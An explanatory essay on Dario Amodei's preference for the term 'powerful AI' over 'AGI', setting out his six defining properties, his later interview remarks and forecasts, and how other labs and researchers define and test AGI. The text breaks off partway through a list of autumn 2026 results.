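# Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" and the dispute over the term "AGI"

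## What Amodei rejected and what he proposed in October 2024

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" where most of the industry uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. He explained the choice in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good that advanced AI might do. In it he wrote that he disliked the term AGI and listed six properties that define powerful AI. People argue about his choice because several of Anthropic's competitors have made AGI their stated goal, and because readers disagree over whether he clarified a confused idea or gave the same idea a more respectable name.

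### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each make a stable armed peace between great powers very hard to keep. He used the phrase for systems that were at least as complex and fast as the human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in almost any industrial or military job. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

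His phrase did not spread. The one that did came up separately around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel describes it as a book on "approaches to powerful AI", coincidentally the term Amodei later used. The working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Although Goertzel did the most to popularize "AGI", he was not very fond of the term either, and he concedes a good part of Amodei's later criticism. He says that no real system is totally general and that, outside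 abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

For some years AGI was a small research community's term, and it competed with others such as "human-level AI". In 2011 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed it as "the emerging term of art", according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*. Companies adopted it during the 2010s; AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* singles out OpenAI. By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek all had plans to build AGI, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *AGI* says the term usually means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

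That wording leaves many questions open. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who writes on AI policy, lists where definitions differ: whether the machine must match people or beat them, whether physical tasks count, whether it must manage most tasks or all of them, and whether what matters is doing valuable work or learning new things as efficiently as a person does. Each answer calls for a different test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the nonprofit that runs the field's annual conference, reports that no test is generally accepted and reviews the candidates. A system could pass any one of them and fail the others. Alan Turing's Imitation Game checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, the Wozniak Coffee Test whether it can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Nilsson Employment Test whether it can do the jobs people are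 paid to do.

Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted AGI Society's review, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, when the testers ran it with their standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers caution that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nonetheless announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", without specifying a definition or test.

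Some researchers also question whether human intelligence can serve as the yardstick. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in people and machines, said on Science Friday's *What Is AGI?* that humans do not really have general intelligence, only specific kinds that suit the environments they live in. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, adds that mental abilities can trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. If these researchers are right, "as general as a human" does not correspond to a point on any scale.

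### Three complaints in a footnote

Amodei argues only briefly against the term. In the body of the essay, he writes just "I dislike the term AGI", in a parenthesis. He gives his reasons in the third footnote, where he calls it "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". The three complaints, about imprecision, sci-fi baggage and hype, are independent of one another.

Of his complaints, Amodei develops the one about science fiction most fully. It comes in the opening pages, where he explains why he and Anthropic had until then said so little about AI's benefits. He writes that people often discuss radical AI futures in a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration. He thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but he worries that the tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and puts most people off.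 The term "AGI" does have science-fiction associations. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, opens with HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *Terminator*. Gubrud's paper, where the phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared, includes insect-sized saboteurs and a technological singularity. Amodei himself ends on a novel by Iain M. Banks, and admits in another footnote that this breaks his own rule.

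The complaint about hype is related to Amodei's opening points about propaganda and grandiosity. When AI companies talk up the benefits of AI, they can look as if they are distracting people from the dangers. Amodei is also "often turned off" by public figures, including company leaders, who talk about "the post-AGI world" as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He is objecting to how people talk, and they could talk about "powerful AI" in the same way. Changing the term helps only if "AGI" itself has come to prompt that kind of talk, which seems plausible, though Amodei offers no evidence for it.

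Amodei addresses imprecision only after the opening, when he gives a definition to make the essay "more precise and grounded". The precision comes entirely from his list of properties. On its own, "powerful AI" conveys less than "AGI" does, since a chess program can be powerful. He could have attached the same six properties to the old term, but a new phrase spared him a quarrel over whether they were the *right* meaning of AGI. He was open about stipulating a meaning, writing that he wanted to "assume a definition" while granting that there was room for disagreement.

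The same footnote offers a second substitute, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which few people remember. It is clumsier than "powerful AI" but more informative, because it names a level of skill and a field. It fits the essay less well, however, because the system Amodei goes on to describe also writes novels and makes videos, and is well above the level of an ordinary expert. He recommends both names because they convey his meaning "without the hype", so he isn't claiming that the names themselves are precise. Business Insider's coverage of the essay that October attributed his preference to the "sci-fi" connotations of AGI.

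### The six properties

Amodei defines powerful AI by what it can do. He thinks it will probably be similar in form to the large language models behind the chatbots of 2024, though he allows that it might have a different architecture or consist of several models working together.

**Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Laureates are outstanding in one field, so the natural reading is that the system beats the best biologists at biology and the best engineers at engineering. Amodei does not say how many fields make up "most". Some of his examples are easier to check than others. If the system proves an unsolved theorem, mathematicians or a proof-checking program can confirm the result. AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes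 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and check it. Whether a system writes "extremely good novels" is a matter of taste, and critics disagree about human novels too.

In a footnote, Amodei defines intelligence as "a general problem-solving capability that can be applied across diverse domains", including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He mentions the dispute over whether one general factor, which psychologists call *g*, underlies different mental skills, but leaves it "for another time". His definition of "powerful AI" therefore still uses "general" and "intelligence", the two words that Goertzel found hardest to defend. But it depends on them less than "AGI" does, since the other five properties don't concern the nature of intelligence.

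**Interfaces.** The system has every means of working that a remote worker has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and internet access. With these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take them. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% by OpenAI's figures. Amodei adds that the system does "all of these tasks" with more skill than the most capable humans, which is stricter than the "most relevant fields" he asks for under intelligence. Taken literally, this would exclude a model that outdid every living mathematician but made mediocre videos, though he probably did not mean it that literally.

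**Autonomy.** Someone can give the system a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it completes the task as a smart employee, rather than a Nobel laureate, would, asking for clarification when necessary. Evaluators can measure the length of task that a system completes unaided, and METR publishes such measurements. Amodei leaves unclear whether he means the time a task would take a person or the time it would take the system. A task that takes a person two working weeks, or about 80 hours, would take a system running at 10 to 100 times human speed between 48 minutes and 8 hours.

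**Powerful AI has no body.** It exists only on a computer, through which it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment. In theory, it could also design new ones for itself. This property is easy to check, and it means that powerful AI could take the coffee test only by controlling a robot.

In Amodei's description of powerful AI, the computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software. In 2024 he expected computing clusters of the necessary size by about 2027. He explains in a footnote that AI systems had already roughly reached this speed range, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Those times fit the range if a person reads 250 words a minute and types 40. A 500-word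 page would take that person two minutes to read, 60 times as long as the model, and twelve and a half minutes to type, about 37 times as long.

These are the most measurable parts of the definition, but they are loose. The speed figure alone spans a factor of ten, so one million copies could match the output of anywhere from 10 million to 100 million people, if nothing else slowed them down. Speed also does little to distinguish powerful AI from earlier systems, since by Amodei's account the chatbots of 2024 were already fast enough.

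**Cooperation.** The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs. Running copies side by side is routine, but it is less clear whether a million of them can cooperate well, and Amodei sets no standard for this. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that a thinking machine could be duplicated "without a 20-year educational process", and that large numbers of such machines could be networked and put to work on large problems. He treated this as a consequence of AGI, whereas Amodei made it part of his definition of powerful AI.

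Amodei summarizes all six properties as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that has become much better known than the list. It conveys the number of AIs and their talent in a few words, but nobody could use it to test a model.

### How high the bar is, and what it is for

Every comparison in the list except the smart employee is with the best people alive. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* similarly defines "full" AGI as top expert level at essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that no human has this type of intelligence. A large group of experts might have it collectively. The usual meaning of AGI is more modest. METR describes AGI as very general and at least at human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, treats generality and level as separate. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first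 large language models general but barely articulate. Amodei keeps most of the generality, raises the level to genius, and adds speed and number of copies, which the usual meaning leaves out. Many people would call a single slow system AGI if it matched a competent office worker at every mental task, but it would fall far short of powerful AI.

He needed the bar that high because he was predicting a roughly tenfold speed-up in biology and medicine. He expects these fields to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI exists, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". In the essay, powerful AI marks "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting".

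Amodei's argument draws on nearly every item in the list. He reasons that much of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that progress is limited by talent. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large population of brilliant researchers could pursue them at the same time. Biologists commonly object that AI can analyze data but cannot produce any. Amodei answers that AI could use its interfaces and laboratory equipment to work as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them, through robots or by telling people what to do. But cells still grow at their own pace, however fast the copies think, so he is very skeptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year and rejects the idea of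 a "Singularity" that transforms the world within days.

With this definition, a reader who doubts the forecast can say which assumption fails, which is harder to do with a forecast about what happens "after AGI". The definition is less useful for deciding when the forecast period begins. Amodei does not say when to start counting if the six properties arrive years apart, and on his own account they might. Models were already fast enough in 2024, the computing clusters were due around 2027, and nobody can say when AI will write the novels the definition requires. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. His January 2026 essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the 2024 definition and added no rule for a system that meets four or five of the six properties.

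## His reasons in interviews and later essays, 2024 to 2026

A month after the essay appeared, Amodei gave a fuller argument against "AGI" to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024). Fridman raised the subject, saying that Amodei disliked the term because it had too much baggage and had become meaningless, but that people are stuck with such terms. Amodei granted that this might be true and that his efforts to change the terms might be "futile". He then made his argument, which he called "a pointless semantic point".

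### The supercomputer comparison

Amodei asked Fridman to imagine that it was 1995. Computers were getting steadily faster, and everyone had a verbal tic of saying that someday there would be supercomputers, which would sequence the genome and do much else. Faster computers would indeed do those things, but "supercomputer" was a vague word for a computer faster than existing ones, and there was no point at which computers began doing "a totally new type of computation". He feels the same way about AGI. He believes in it if the word means that AI will keep improving, gradually do more of what people do, become smarter than they are and go on from there. But he thinks the word often means "some discrete or separate thing", and in that sense he considers it "a meaningless buzzword".

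As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI's abilities improve smoothly, as the speed of computers did.
2. On a smooth curve, no point separates one kind of thing from another.
3. People often use "AGI" for a separate kind of thing that will one day arrive.
4. So "AGI", used in that way, refers to nothing.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, and some of the evidence against it comes from Amodei. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he said that a statistical average of how well a model predicts the next word in a text improves smoothly. Researchers can sometimes forecast that average to several significant figures. Particular abilities, such as arithmetic or coding, are much harder to forecast, and some appear abruptly. If "AGI" refers to an ability, it could arrive suddenly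 even while the average kept improving smoothly.

He had a partial answer to this as well. Before a model learns to add, the probability it gives to the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 1,000, so a continuous process often lies behind the apparent jump. The premise therefore still describes what happens inside the model, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the model, because one that adds correctly one time in 1,000 is useless as a calculator.

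Premise 2 holds for kinds of thing but not for consequences. In a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei said there would be "certain distinguished points on the exponential". One might be when a country could no longer rely on its nuclear deterrent, and another when one side's AI could see into every computer system that lacked an equivalent defense. He didn't know whether to expect one critical moment, a few, or a longer window. Any of these would matter a great deal, even if the curve were smooth on either side.

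The conclusion is also narrower than "meaningless buzzword" suggests, since it applies to people who expect AGI to arrive as a new kind of thing but not to those who use the word for a stated level of ability.

### A threshold of his own

In the essay, Amodei called powerful AI "the threshold" from which his forecast for biology and medicine begins. A month later he told Fridman that there is "no point at which you pass the threshold", but in February 2026 he told Patel that the arrival of powerful AI would be "the starting gun". If the supercomputer argument counts against the term "AGI", it seems to count against "powerful AI" too.

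The best reply is that people can set a threshold without claiming to have discovered it. The law in many countries makes people adults at 18, though nobody supposes that they change overnight. Amodei chose the level he calls powerful AI in the same way, described it, and used it to mark when his forecast begins. He objects to people who treat AGI as a threshold that exists whatever anyone decides, like the boiling point of water.

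This reply clears him of contradiction, but it also removes much of the case for changing the word, because anyone can draw a line and call it AGI. Such a line is also useful only if other people can tell when it has been crossed. People can tell when someone turns eighteen because birthdays have dates, but powerful AI has no equivalent date.

His 2023 interview arguably contains a better argument against "AGI". When Patel asked when AI would reach roughly human level, Amodei answered, "It depends on the thresholds." He said a model that seemed like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. He was much less sure when models might become an existential danger, take over most AI research or change how the economy works. On this argument, "human level" combines several thresholds that models might reach at different times. The argument doesn't depend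 on smooth curves, but it also applies to a definition with six parts.

Separating the thresholds was useful. In the second interview, Patel agreed that the prediction about an hour's conversation had come true, but he was unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had described the ability narrowly enough for Patel to check it separately from the economic effect that Patel had attached to it.

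Amodei doesn't always treat powerful AI as an arbitrary line. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to suppose that a literal country of geniuses "were to materialize somewhere in the world in ~2027". He told Patel a month later that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. In 2024 he had made fun of the idea that somebody would notice the line being crossed. The remarks are compatible, since people can recognize AI that is well past the line without agreeing on where the line is. Still, describing powerful AI as a country that materializes makes it sound like an event, and this encourages the kind of thinking that the supercomputer comparison was meant to discourage.

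Amodei also has a business reason to want a date, because AI companies have to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it believed its own forecasts. Amodei replied that a company that bought on an enormous scale for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead. For this purpose, he can accept a somewhat vague threshold, but not one that leaves the date uncertain by more than a year.

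### From "marketing term" to "totally meaningless"

In January 2025 Amodei told CNBC that AGI was a "marketing term" and that he preferred to speak of a "country of geniuses in a data center", Windows Central reported. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, had just predicted at the launch of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project that AGI was coming very soon, so the remark had an obvious target. It differs from Amodei's complaint to Fridman because it concerns why companies use the word, which is a separate question from whether the word is well defined.

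By July 2025 he had combined the two complaints and made them stronger. Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology podcast, asked him why his timeline was about the shortest of any major lab leader's. Amodei replied that it depended on what one meant by a timeline, and that "AGI" and "superintelligence" were "totally meaningless" terms that sounded like marketing, "something designed to activate people's dopamine" (The Singju Post, 2025). He was referring to company leaders who announce that they have achieved AGI and are moving on to superintelligence. This is at least an example of the habit he had described to Fridman, of treating AGI as a station that the train passes through.

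Amodei's later claim that "AGI" is "totally meaningless" is harder to defend than his conditional position in 2024, when he accepted one sense of the term and rejected another. A phrase like "matches people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks" is vague, but it has some meaning because it excludes a chess program.

Amodei suggested to Kantrowitz that, instead of using either term, people think in terms of exponential progress, with a better model coming out every few months. He thinks people are bad at judging this sort of growth. Something that doubles every six months is only one-sixteenth of the way to a given level two years before reaching it. Someone who waits for AGI will therefore see little to worry about until quite late. This is a good practical reason to watch the trend, and it applies equally to someone who waits for powerful AI.

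### "I never use those terms"

Amodei also told Kantrowitz that he had been consistent over the years: "You'll see in public, I never use those terms." Taken literally, this is false, since he used "AGI" in four answers in the 2023 interview with Patel. He said, for instance, that no single entity, including Anthropic, should make decisions about AGI on behalf of humanity, and that stealing it would be like stealing nuclear missiles. Patel had used the word in his question each time, and the interview took place more than a year before Amodei published his own term.

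Other people have also used the term "AGI" in connection with Amodei's public appearances. On January 20, 2026, he shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Their session was called "The Day After AGI", according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. Robin Pomeroy, who hosts a podcast for the World Economic Forum, introduced an episode featuring both men by asking what happens "when AI becomes AGI", and Hassabis spoke of what follows "after AGI arrives". The session title implies that AGI will arrive on a particular day, which Amodei had denied to Fridman. Speaking in the session doesn't mean Amodei used the term himself, but it suggests Fridman was right that people are stuck with it.

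Fortune (2026) reported that at the same meeting Amodei said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, while Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Claims about jobs can avoid the disputed term, but people misread them too. The next month, Amodei complained to Patel that people had taken his earlier forecast, that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He listed the stages in between: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of everything an engineer does, including testing and writing memos, then does all of today's engineering tasks. Even then, he said, engineers might have new work to do.

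That February interview also contains the clearest exceptions to "never". The headings that mention "AGI" are Patel's, but Amodei uses the word himself at least three times. He said that not even "AGI or powerful AI or 'country of geniuses in a data center'" would be an infinitely compelling product, treating the three as roughly the same. He worried that authoritarian rule would be more serious "in the age of AGI". And when Patel mentioned people who think that AI is basically at AGI already and only needs time to spread, he replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", a denial that would make little sense if the word were totally meaningless. The charitable reading is that he was using his host's vocabulary, as he had in 2023, and he did switch to "country of geniuses" in his next answer.

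The month before, Daniela Amodei, his sister and Anthropic's president, had given CNBC a different reason for dropping the term. She said AGI was once "kind of a useful concept" for asking when AI would be as capable as a human, but "by some definitions of that, we've already surpassed that." Her clearest example was coding, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

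Her argument depends on "AGI" having meanings, since a system can't surpass a meaningless standard. It is consistent with her brother's denial that AI has reached AGI if they had different definitions in mind, which would itself be a reason to specify a definition whenever one uses the word. But meeting some definitions doesn't make the others obsolete. People can still ask when AI will be able to do every office job, and its ability to code doesn't settle that.

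### "Powerful AI" in the later essays

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei turned from AI's benefits to its risks and again began "by being precise about what level of AI we are talking about". He reused his 2024 definition to describe the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him.

He is less exact once the argument begins. He asks the reader to play national security adviser to a major state and assess a new country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, though the definition doesn't mention statesmen. The definition puts the speed of powerful AI at 10 to 100 times that of a human, but in the thought experiment AI can run "hundreds of times faster", and a few words later the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours. These differences matter little to his warning, since such a country would be alarming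 at any of those speeds, but they show that his argument relies mostly on the slogan "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz counted twelve times in the essay.

Readers have also equated his term with the words he was trying to avoid. Fridman treated it as another name for AGI when he asked for a timeline to "AGI, A.K.A. powerful AI, A.K.A. super useful AI", and Amodei joked that he would start using the last of these. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, refers instead to "superintelligence (here 'powerful AI')", the stage that is supposed to come after AGI.

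By June 2026, Amodei was capitalizing the term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes of "what I've called *Powerful AI*" and uses the term for where the curve of AI progress is heading. His proposals for regulation instead apply to "frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced ones. He wants the government to require testing and audits of these models, and to block or reverse the release of any that fall short on safety. He says the risks are already here, citing the threat to cybersecurity from Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which implies that it would make no sense for regulation to wait for powerful AI.

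Like "supercomputer", "frontier model" refers to whatever is ahead of the rest at the time, and nobody expects a model to become a new kind of thing by joining the frontier. Lawmakers can still set a threshold if they need one. Amodei notes that two state transparency laws, SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That figure is arbitrary, but a company can check whether it is exempt.

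### When he expects it

Amodei's October 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI. The next month he told Fridman that models had gone from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate and were approaching PhD level, at about a year per step. He extended that trend to get 2026 or 2027. He called the method "totally unscientific", thought a mild delay was most likely, and could imagine worlds in which powerful AI didn't arrive for 100 years. He also predicted that people would clip the dates and crop out the caveats. The episode opens with a clip that includes the dates and the 100-year caveat but omits the mild delay.

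In July 2025 Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within the next two years at 20 or 25%. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further off. In February he told Patel that he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe three. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the regular gains from more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer".

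The June forecast points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Over 20 months, his earliest date slipped by about a year, and powerful AI stayed one to two years away. Sceptics may see a date that keeps slipping as it gets closer. In his defense, he told Fridman to expect a delay of about that size, and he hedged every one of these dates.

Amodei remembers his forecast as firmer than it was. He told Patel he had said that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", but *Machines of Loving Grace* says only that it "could" happen. Patel also read out Anthropic's prediction that systems with intellectual capabilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" would exist by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei said that the description came from the essay, but the essay's definition requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. An AI that only matched the laureates would meet that part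 of Anthropic's prediction but would not count as powerful AI.

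## How other laboratories define AGI, compared with "powerful AI"

Amodei's competitors mostly kept the term "AGI" and defined it themselves. OpenAI's definition is based on paid work, while Google DeepMind's definitions are based on mental ability. Amodei's "powerful AI" has elements of both, since it must have genius in most fields and the autonomy of a good employee.

### Paid work and the Microsoft contract

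OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing partly because employers already judge work, and many people mainly want to know whether AI can do their jobs. But the Charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or who decides. It also doesn't restrict the work to computers, so a literal reading might exclude a system that could write every contract and program in the world but couldn't lay bricks or nurse patients.

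Small changes in wording greatly change how hard the definition is to meet. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as an AI system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. That version excludes physical work and requires AI only to match humans, not outperform them.

From 2019 to April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Unlike the Charter's test, this one depended on potential profits, so a narrow product that sold extremely well could pass,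 while a brilliant one could fail if rivals sold something similar for less.

Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025), though OpenAI did not publish the criteria. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would end, as would Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 either way.

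The panel arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that no contractual trigger depended on AGI any longer and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as closing the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman stopped short of formally declaring AGI, even though a declaration that could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money a year earlier would by then have cost it nothing.

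### Mental ability

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems separately on performance and breadth of ability. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Levels of AGI* placed the chatbots of its day below these, at "Emerging" AGI. Narrow systems receive the same grades, so AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

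The "Competent" level is closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and powerful AI is far above it. Even a Virtuoso AGI, which performs at the 99th percentile, might not be smart enough to count as powerful AI, because a field of 100,000 researchers has 1,000 people at or above that percentile and few of them have a Nobel Prize.

Morris and colleagues were less exact about breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized them for treating it as either "narrow" or "general" and proposed five levels instead. Amodei's phrase "most relevant fields" is also inexact about breadth.

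Shane Legg, who proposed the term "AGI" for Goertzel's book, now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Under Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

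Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, which is a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he has also proposed an "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. In June he had said three to five, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also predicted a century of change within a decade, much as Amodei expects from powerful AI in biology and medicine.

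The most detailed definition comes mainly from outside the large laboratories. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. An AI can score up to 10 points on each of ten abilities. Three are largely learned (mathematics, literacy and knowledge of the world). Three concern memory (keeping information in mind while using it, storing it for the long term, and recalling it later). The other four are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, handling images, handling sound, and speed at simple tasks.

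A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. These were the only scores on the project's website in August 2026. GPT-5 received all 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. It received only 3 for speed, although Amodei thinks models passed his speed requirement in 2024. His requirement covers how fast they read and write text, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues also test things like reaction time and moving a pointer.

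*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, because strength in one ability can hide the absence of another. A system that could not store any new long-term memories could still score 90%. This is a good reason to distrust the scores as a measure of progress, but it doesn't affect the 100% threshold, since a system that scores zero in any ability can't reach it.

Google DeepMind has since moved away from a single score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, a less demanding standard than the skilled adults used in 2023. They don't treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly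 on hardware, and they doubt that anyone can isolate creativity and measure it objectively. Amodei's definition includes speed, as well as creativity in the form of writing extremely good novels.

### Effects on the world

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, likes the term because it focuses on what matters most about AI, and because it could include a system that was superb at science and poor at most other jobs. Its drawback is that it doesn't specify which abilities would be transformative.

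Todd also makes a good case for setting the bar at human level. AI that can do only some of what a person can is a tool that makes people more productive, but AI that could do almost everything a person can might be like adding workers, which could affect growth much more. On this view, a genius-level bar like Amodei's is too high, because the important change could happen once AI is merely competent at almost everything.

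| Term | What it measures | Where the bar is | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Skill, interfaces, autonomy, speed, copies, cooperation | Above a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Not stated |
| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | Economically valuable work | Better than humans at most of it | Not stated |
| AGI (Microsoft contract, 2023 terms as reported) | Ability to generate profit | About $100 billion | OpenAI, with a panel to verify from October 2025 |
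| Competent AGI (*Levels of AGI*) | Performance and breadth | Median skilled adult at most tasks | Not stated |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Cognitive abilities | Everything the human mind can do | Not stated |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Typical cognitive tasks | No weak point after months of searching | Teams of testers |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult on all ten | Anyone who runs the tests |
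| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Effects on society | The industrial revolution | Not stated |

### Applying the definitions to autumn 2026

The same evidence can lead to different conclusions under different definitions of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under economic definitions, it remained undecided without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another assessor might get different results.

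Four results from autumn 2026 allow a more current comparison.

- In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. A computer verified it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that in work of this kind people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.
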